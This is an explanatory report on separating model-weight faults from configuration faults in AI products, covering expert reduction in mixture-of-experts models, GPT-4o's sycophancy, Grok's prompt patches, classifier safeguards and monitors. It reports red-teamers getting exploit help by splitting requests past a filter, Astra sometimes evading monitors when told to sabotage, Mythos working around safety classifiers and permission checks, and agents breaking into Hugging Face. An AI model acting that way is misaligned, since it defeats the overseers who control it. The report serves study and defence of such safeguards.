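None of these faults is known to have made a model less safe, but a change made purely for speed can do so, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, found. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain dozens of small subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the k with the highest scores. If h is the token's activation, fᵢ is expert i and wᵢ is the weight the router gives it, then these experts together contribute:

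Σ wᵢ(h) · fᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

In vLLM, a program for running language models, an operator can lower k by changing one line of configuration. The model's weights stay the same, although some go unused, so k belongs to c. With about two thirds of the usual experts, the six models the researchers timed generated text 15% to 28% faster when handling eight requests at once, mainly because the processor had less to read from memory.

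The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to nine models, and a classifier called Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. One result looks alarming. It comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally runs eight experts per token, and concerns plain requests with no attempt to trick the model:

| Experts active | Answers judged harmful | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 2.54% | 84.5% |
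| 2 | 31.57% | 3.1% |

Cutting the number of experts from eight to four raised the count only from 6 answers to 12, which could be chance. With two experts, the model barely works. Of the 147 answers that went from safe to harmful, 67 were degenerate, meaning more than half of their three-word sequences were repeats. Under a second classifier, which ignores answers with too little real content, the harmful rate rose by only 1.48 points, so most of the other 80 answers were probably not much use either. This result is weak evidence about whether a working model would refuse less.

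The better evidence comes from a mild reduction, to about two thirds of the experts, which an earlier study had recommended because it preserved accuracy. Here each request came with a jailbreak, a piece of text that told the model not to apologise or add disclaimers:

| Model | Experts active | Answers judged harmful | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6% → 65.0% | 58.2% → 57.6% |
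| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2% → 33.7% | 51.9% → 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6% → 50.2% | 52.8% → 50.9% |
| Ling-lite | 6 → 4 | 41.7% → 42.6% | 69.9% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 10.0% → 5.7% | 79.7% → 77.9% |
| Moonlight | 6 → 4 | 86.9% → 81.6% | 66.9% → 66.1% |

The result for Qwen1.5-MoE is convincing because none of its newly harmful answers were degenerate, and two people who did not know which configuration had produced each answer found a 13.6-point rise in clearly harmful answers. An operator who checked only general knowledge would have seen a loss of 0.6 points and probably approved the change. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the human labels showed a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became safer, so removing experts does not affect safety the same way in every model.

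The damage also depended on the request. Without the jailbreak, the rate for Qwen1.5-MoE was 7.6% with either number of experts. Running fewer experts seems to have weakened the model's resistance to the jailbreak, which a test using only plain requests would have missed.

Dropping an expert from Qwen1.5-MoE turned 101 of its refusals into harmful answers, and 92 of those answers differed from the original refusal at the first token. The change shifted the activations slightly away from refusal on almost every request that the model had refused. This shift mattered most where the model had been close to answering. Among the third of refusals with the least certain first token, 70% turned into harmful answers, compared with 13% of the most certain third.

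The three models that became less safe also don't rescale the router's weights when they run fewer experts, so the remaining experts contribute less in total. Ling-lite normally rescales them, and when the researchers switched this off, its harmful rate rose by about 5 points. The lost contribution is therefore probably part of the cause, but not all of it, because Qwen1.5-MoE still became less safe when the researchers restored the total.

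Their remedy, also called SafeStart, runs all the usual experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to the reduced number. Under the same jailbreak, it left the three affected models within 1.3 points of their original rates of harmful replies. It kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the server processed fixed batches of 8 or 32 requests, but only 60% to 65% on Qwen1.5-MoE when requests arrived at random times, at one to four per second. On 889 new requests, it met the researchers' standard for two of the three models but removed only about half of the increase in harmful replies for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

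SafeStart can fail when a jailbreak dictates the opening words of the reply, because the model may then decide whether to help only after the eight protected tokens. Under such a jailbreak, Ling-lite's harmful rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points when it ran fewer experts throughout. The researchers tested only open models, the largest with 57 billion parameters, so their results don't show that any commercial chatbot has become less safe in this way.

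## Prompts and filters laid over trained behaviour

A fault that comes from training stays in the model weights until the company replaces them. Until then, the company can counter the fault with a line in the system prompt or a filter. OpenAI added such a line in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter people

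The updated model praised people too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal might score correctness and another how much users like the reply. If the total is a weighted sum, the reward for a reply y is:

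R(y) = w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even if nobody touches the primary signal, because its influence depends on its share of the total. Suppose that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented:

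| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training starts to favour the flattering reply once feedback makes up more than a third of the total weight. Two new signals that both reward agreement, each with a fifth of the weight, could therefore look harmless when tested separately but make training favour flattery when combined. OpenAI describes something similar, saying that its changes each looked beneficial individually but may each have contributed when combined. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of its reward signals.

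ChatGPT's memory, a product feature that carries information about a user into new conversations, may have made the flattery worse for some people. OpenAI saw cases of this but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### A prompt patch on Sunday, a rollback on Monday

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

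The update changed θ to θ′. The Sunday patch then changed c to c′ but left θ′ in place, so users got replies drawn from p(y | x, c′; θ′) until the rollback reached them. OpenAI wrote that the patch was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact", but it gave no failure rates from before and after the patch, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

A leak suggests that the old prompt contributed to the flattery. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the repair. The earlier version told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The later one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

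The earlier line resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's extremist replies. A reply that matches the mood of someone thrilled about a bad business plan will probably sound thrilled too. The leak is also plausible, since OpenAI confirmed that it had edited the prompt and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine both "core training techniques and system prompts" to steer the model away from flattery.

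But the comparison only shows what OpenAI changed, not what caused the flattery. A company would also add a line against flattery if it were using the prompt to correct a fault that came entirely from training. It would help to know when the line about the user's vibe entered the prompt. If ChatGPT had used that line for months with the old weights and few people had complained, the line alone was not enough to cause the problem.

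Experts Goldman interviewed doubted that a quick fix would be enough. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". A prompt doesn't teach a model anything lasting, but it could have a similar effect within a conversation. The model had called Goldman's outline "absolutely pivotal". With a prompt against flattery, it might drop that praise and still agree with everything in the outline.

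### Grok 4's habits

In July 2025, xAI used lines in Grok 4's system prompt to counter two behaviours that the prompt had not asked for. When a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. The Decoder reports that users found similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy.

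xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, knew that xAI had made it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. The wording of the question mattered. When a user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, the model gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

By July 13, xAI had added a stopgap instruction telling Grok not to form preferences automatically from its developers' public statements. Two days later, the prompt required answers to come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The earlier request for balanced sources had not prevented the searches, so xAI named the people and organisations that the model should not copy.

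Grok's other habit was looking up its own surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. To prevent this, xAI added lines to the prompt, reproduced by Willison (2025), instructing the model to rely on its own knowledge and values for questions about its behaviour and preferences as well as its identity.

Under this patch, Grok is told to avoid searching when someone asks about its behaviour, such as why it praised Hitler the week before, although its training data probably doesn't contain the answer. The instruction to rely on its own values also leaves its answers dependent on the weights, and its habit of deferring to Musk seems to have come from there. Musk had just complained that problems in the foundation model limited what he could fix with a prompt.

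### The goblins in GPT-5.5

A prompt can also help create a trained fault, as OpenAI found when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI trained its models to adopt this personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for doing so was higher for replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

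The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Removing the personality would not be enough to remove the habit, because during training mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's own replies then became examples for further training, which could reinforce the habit.

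OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data that mentioned the creatures, but for GPT-5.5 it had to rely on the instruction in Codex's prompt.

According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt twice forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published a command for restoring the creatures, which deletes every line of the prompt that contains "goblins".

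OpenAI relied on the GPT-4o patch alone for only about a day, because it had an acceptable older model to restore. It had no earlier version of GPT-5.5 without the habit, so Codex needs its patch for as long as it runs those weights.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

Developers usually add prompt patches after they discover a problem. Anthropic instead designed Claude Fable 5 from the start to depend on classifier safeguards outside its weights, because it considered the model too dangerous to offer to everyone without them. It also sells the same model as Claude Mythos 5.

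These classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's replies to train a competing model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), users see a notice whenever such a request goes to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad at first, so most questions about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the fallback model.

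A company can offer more than two versions of the same model by changing which filters are on. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cybersecurity filters still on. Training a separate model for each group would be much more work.

In September 2026, Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the cybersecurity filter works:

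1. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged traffic. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation.
3. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request.

The filter also enforces a policy based on who is likely to benefit. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because a program's own developers usually have it, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those.

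In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. With the safeguards off and some of the browser's defences absent, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but Anthropic says that its classifiers consistently trigger on all its cybersecurity capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gives users no additional help with such tasks therefore depends on the filter.

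Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get around the filter and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers obtained one by splitting the work into requests that looked educational or defensive and using a weaker model to supply the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, which would mean that Fable added little, but the company reports no measurement of this. The sessions also show that a filter that judges each conversation by its contents can miss an attack spread across several conversations, each of which may be harmless on its own.

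### A system prompt that hid a weaker model

Anthropic also measured how its system prompt affects more ordinary safety failures. It ran the tests below without the additional production safeguards, so the difference between the columns comes mainly from the prompt and other parts of the claude.ai product:

| Result | Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
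| Harmless replies to harmful requests | Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate handling of long child-safety conversations | Fable 5.1 | 84% | 100% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt cut the rate of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% but caused a few unnecessary refusals. That is a large benefit, even if a safety line may change little inside a model on general queries. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failing replies refused the main request and discouraged drug use but then gave procedural details.

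In the first two rows, the newer model did worse than its predecessor by more than two percentage points without a system prompt, but the two were practically equal with it. A user of claude.ai could not have noticed this decline, because the product stayed as safe on this measure even though the model became less safe. The product's safety now depends more on the prompt. A developer who uses the API and writes no safety instructions doesn't get the same protection, although Anthropic applies other safeguards there.

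### What OpenAI trained into Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also relies on filters, but OpenAI has put more emphasis on training the model itself to refuse. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits.

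OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran without the production filters, so the difference reflects training. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat earlier models. But half of the attacks came from an attacking program that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, so the improvement is probably not due to memorisation alone.

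Several systems then check what the trained model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these:

- **Activation classifiers** watch the model's internal activations in higher-risk uses. If a harmful reply seems likely, the product stops showing text to the user until another check has finished.
- **A two-stage misuse monitor** scans all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model decides which replies to block.
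- **A misalignment monitor** reads the model's reasoning and actions, looking for things that the user did not ask for, such as deleting data. It can pause or end the conversation.

A setting can select between behaviours trained into a model's weights. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to follow both a standard refusal policy and a stricter one, and it turns on the stricter policy for accounts that it considers risky.

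Vetted defenders can get a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how many requests for defensive security work Astra completed with and without it:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test a system | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced and less restricted cybersecurity work.

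Anthropic claims that the filters on Fable 5.1 reduce its usefulness for cyberattacks to that of an older model. OpenAI claims that Astra's safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment (training the model to behave as intended) the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI adds that its monitors cannot replace good alignment, and hopes that future models will never trigger them.

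### The case for layers

No trained refusal is perfect, and a filter gives the company another chance to stop a harmful reply. If the product releases a harmful reply only when the model complies and the filter misses it, then:

Pr(harmful reply) = Pr(model complies) × Pr(filter misses | model complies)

Astra complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. If a filter missed 5% of harmful replies (a hypothetical figure) and its errors were independent of the model's, about 0.4% of the attacks would get through.

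The filter helps less if the same tricks fool both it and the model. In the worst case, the model complies with everything the filter misses, and the overall failure rate is 5%. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

Prompts and filters also let a company treat users differently. A hospital's security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker may want the same exploit. If training removed the skill from the weights, the model could help neither of them. A company can also adjust a filter that blocks too much without retraining the main model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

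### The case that danger is one setting away

The objection to filters is that the skill remains in the weights. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1, because the filters and the fallback to Opus 4.8 are in Anthropic's product layer. A mistake within the company could also remove the filters. Anthropic's servers misrouted requests for weeks in 2025, and a code update at xAI restored instructions that nobody meant to use. Neither accident switched off a filter for dangerous requests, but a similar one could.

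In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented this. If that is right, the safeguards were adequate, but the agents were running without them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that frontier models have sometimes taken harmful actions nobody requested in tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

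A safeguard may also cover only part of a product. Astra's misalignment monitor does not run on one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, which doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On certain requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. It runs alongside the model without delaying the model's actions, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

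Safeguards outside the model still depend partly on its weights, so a new set of weights can weaken a safeguard that nobody has edited. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each one. Its misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage undetected, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

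A filter provides less protection if the model behind it works around it, which may happen during ordinary work. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and a few related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task.

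### How much one change can remove

The argument for layers is sound, but it assumes that they fail separately. If a misconfigured server skips the misuse monitor, Astra's trained refusals still stop most attacks, so the outcome is worse but not disastrous. Giving an account Daybreak Blue by mistake is more serious. That single change raises the completion of exploit requests from 2.4% to 92%, so it must loosen most of the barriers to that task at once. OpenAI keeps its monitoring on for these accounts, still blocks the highest-risk help, and requires individual members to use stronger account security, which makes the mistake less likely and limits the damage.

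On the published evidence, Fable 5.1 depends more heavily on one layer, the filter, for cybersecurity. Anthropic trains its models to refuse malicious requests, and Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious programming tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. But Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8 holds only while the filter works. Anthropic could reduce this risk by, for example, sending every request to Opus 4.8 whenever the filter's classifier doesn't respond. That would not help if the classifier responded on time but gave the wrong answer.

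## Finding out which layer caused a failure

Anthropic discovered that its system prompt was hiding a weaker model because it had tested two models both with and without the prompt. The same design can trace the cause of a failure. An investigator keeps the weights fixed and changes the configuration, then keeps the configuration fixed and changes the weights, using the same mix of requests throughout. Let c₀ and θ₀ be the old configuration and weights, and c₁ and θ₁ the new ones. The two effects are then:

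effect of the configuration = r(c₁, θ₀) − r(c₀, θ₀)

effect of the weights = r(c₀, θ₁) − r(c₀, θ₀)

Both formulas start from the old product. An investigator could equally start from the new one and undo each change in turn. The two methods agree only if the prompt has the same effect with either set of weights.

### A failure that neither layer causes alone

Suppose a company releases a new prompt and a new model on the same day, and the share of harmful replies rises from 1% to 12%. Its engineers then test all four combinations. These rates are invented:

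| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| New prompt | 1.5% | 12.0% |

An engineer who restores the old prompt sees the rate fall by 10 points and blames the prompt. A colleague who restores the old weights sees it fall by 10.5 points and blames the model. Between them they have explained 20.5 points of an 11-point rise. Someone who starts from the old product finds that the new prompt adds only 0.5 points and the new weights only 1. The missing 9.5 points are the interaction, which has the same form as the interaction between two conflicting prompt lines:

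12.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 9.5

With 1,000 replies per combination, the standard error of this figure is about 1.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The Shapley value can still divide the blame by averaging each layer's effect over the two starting points. It assigns 5.25 of the 11 points to the prompt and 5.75 to the weights. This split is a convention. The new prompt does almost none of the damage by itself, even though the split assigns it about half.

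Whether a failure is labeled a configuration failure can also depend on the order of release. If the company had shipped the model on Monday and the prompt on Tuesday, the jump would have come on Tuesday and met the definition of a configuration failure. If it had shipped the prompt first, the same final product would have looked like a failure of the new weights. Rolling back either one would work, so the company can choose the easier rollback without deciding which layer was at fault. By xAI's description, its line-by-line ablations of Grok's prompt varied only the prompt, so they could not reveal this kind of interaction.

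Something similar happens in real products. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 health questions from patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, through both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. They counted how often a reply tried to continue the conversation, for example by asking for more information:

| | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 70.7% | 98.0% |
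| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 67.3% |

ChatGPT made this behaviour more common with one model and less common with the other. The average across the two models differed by only about two points between the API and ChatGPT, so reporting only the average would have hidden both effects. The medical content of the replies varied much less.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, however. GPT-5.4 ran with extended reasoning and web search, while GPT-5.3 ran with neither, and ChatGPT may also give each model a different system prompt. The reversal shows that a finding about the product layer may not hold for the next model, but it does not show whether the new weights caused the change.

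### Replaying Grok's old prompts

In 2025 the New York Times tested how past system prompts affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. WBUR (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of answers, which suggests that the reporters asked each question repeatedly.

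One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, which told it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Accounts of the remaining answers differ. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers, mostly on such topics, had moved to the left, as does heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

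If an answer stayed on the left, the prompts merely failed to move it, but if it moved left, they had the opposite effect from the one Musk seems to have wanted. One possible reason for a move left is that instructions to be politically incorrect or to distrust the mainstream media don't name a side, so the direction depends partly on the weights.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison amounts to an ablation of the whole prompt and is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the public bot's slant, provided that both versions used the same weights.

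The replay doesn't fully recreate what people saw on X, because a question sent through the API arrives without the surrounding thread and the posts that X's software would normally fetch. xAI also released Grok 4 on July 9, so the public bot may have had different weights in May and on July 11. Running the replay on a single model isolates the effect of the prompts but leaves out any effect of new weights, while using each period's own model would mix the two effects.

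### Detecting a change from the answers alone

A replay requires the old prompts, and companies often keep these secret. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tried to detect prompt changes from a chatbot's answers alone, with a test that other researchers had designed to find out whether someone was using a stolen system prompt. It works as follows:

1. Ask the chatbot the same questions several times each on two dates.
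2. Use another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings.
3. Average the embeddings for each date, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and compute their cosine similarity, s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖). This equals 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both dates, deal them at random into two equal groups, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

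The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is at or below s. If nothing has changed, the real split by date should look like any random one. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a change.

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by giving a model a neutral prompt and then a biased one. As a control, they used the same prompt both times in some trials. Adding up their results gives these error rates:

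| Change to the system prompt | Models | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious belief | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, which the model must not mention | The same three | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian worldview, added to Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most impressive because the questions were about politics in general, not the conspiracy theories. The perfect score in the Grok 4 trial is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers wrote only one biased version of the long prompt and so detected the same edit 37 times. The trial also had only 13 controls, and a test with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 trials. The researchers could not try the method on Grok's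 "white genocide" prompt of May 2025 because xAI never published it.

The test is also so sensitive that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it, which means an alarm doesn't show that the chatbot's politics have changed. And with a threshold of 0.05, someone who ran the test every day for a year would get about 18 false alarms from a chatbot that never changed.

Kröger and Barkett assumed that the weights stayed the same, so any change they detected had to come from the prompt. Nobody outside the company can assume this about a commercial chatbot. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a different statistical test on samples of text, but a positive result likewise shows only that something behind the API changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a change as a change in θ, yet its list of possible modifications includes system prompt edits alongside fine-tuning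 and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). These methods can show roughly when a product changed, which helps an investigator know where to look, but they can't separate c from θ.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Even a large, well-described change can remain unexplained. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their views on abortion in conversation, asked whether it should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the assistants' answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

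Grok 3, tested in February 2026, tended to agree with whoever was asking. When it took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3, tested in July, still accommodated conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones. But it no longer accommodated liberals, and its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed it.

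Both versions often refused to take a position. With refusals scored as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit of average bias alone would have shown little change. Some groups are small, since Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice, but the change for liberal users is based on more answers.

Timoneda writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why". In the two-by-two table, he has data for the old product and the new one but for neither of the mixed combinations. Outsiders can't fill those in, because Grok 3 is no longer available. He could compare the releases only because he had saved the February conversations.

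The weights are the more likely cause, because Timoneda used Grok 4.3 through xAI's API, which would normally leave out the consumer product's prompt. But a company can add text on its own servers, as OpenAI does with the date, so new hidden instructions could also be the cause. It is also unclear from the results whether xAI intended the change.

### The same model through its API and its product

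Most outside tests use an API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Their results apply to a consumer product only if the product and the API behave alike. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that the two often behave differently. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times each, through both the API and the website. They submitted the API and website versions of each question within seconds of each other, turned off memory, and disabled tools where they could.

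Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. Repeated answers to the same question also agreed more often through the API, at 96.9% against 94.8%. The gap was largest on a test of sycophancy, in which the model reads two versions of a personal dispute with the moral roles reversed and fails if it sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these disputes through the API but only 44.2% on the website. A safety audit through the API would have missed much of this sycophancy.

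Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. For five of the systems, they added a system prompt that had circulated publicly. This brought the consistency of the answers close to the website's, but the average size of the gap in scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. These averages are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort affected it in only one of eight comparisons.

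The real ChatGPT and Claude prompts may still affect accuracy. The circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment rules out only those texts as a cause. Hidden routing, server software and output filters could also contribute to the gap between each website and its API. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the two used the same weights, so the gap may not come from configuration at all.

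Differences between the API and ChatGPT can also distort comparisons between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and 14 with GPT-5 through the API, and the same number with each in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the behaviour was more intense in ChatGPT. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated how much the newer model had improved. The samples are small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the gap matters because OpenAI offers these API models specifically for evaluating the ones in ChatGPT.

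The same model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. In August 2025, the API model gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as challenging the user or suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was reversed on the same 14 opening messages. OpenAI could have changed the weights, the configuration or both. An outsider who relied on the name to keep θ fixed would have compared two different systems without knowing it.

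### What outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can't remove a line from a hidden prompt or restore an earlier version, and they can't run old weights under a new configuration once the company has withdrawn the model. The product's website runs the real configuration, but outsiders can't change one part of it at a time, and the company's terms of service may forbid automated testing. Some parts of a product have no API equivalent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's router moves sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that outsiders can't test this at scale.

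An outsider with partial access can reach a confident but wrong conclusion. In the invented example, an outsider might test the new weights through an API that leaves out the new prompt. If the model behaves there as it does under the old prompt, it will fail 2% of the time, and the new weights will seem almost harmless. But restoring the old weights would have cut the product's failure rate from 12% to 1.5%. The company can discover this effect if it has kept its old prompts, code and weights.

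### Asking the chatbot

People who can't run these tests often ask the chatbot why it misbehaved. Its answer is weak evidence, because the model generates it like any other reply. The model can copy its system prompt accurately because the prompt is in its input, but it can also invent instructions. Grok gave several versions of its May 2025 instructions, and they can't all have been exact.

Other parts of the product don't appear in the model's input. A chatbot can't look up its own weights, see a filter that runs after it has replied, or check whether a router chose it for the conversation. It can still give a fluent explanation of any of them, perhaps based on news reports about itself. A rollback also replaces the prompt that was in use during the failure, so a chatbot asked about the failure afterwards bases its answer on the restored prompt.

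A system prompt that a model recites is more credible when separate accounts receive identical text, as happened with DALL-E 3, or when the company confirms it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how xAI confirmed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk's critics.

An outsider can also use the recited text as the system prompt in the API and see whether the failure appears. If it does, that text can cause the failure with those weights. The real prompt may still have been different, since other instructions can produce the same behaviour.

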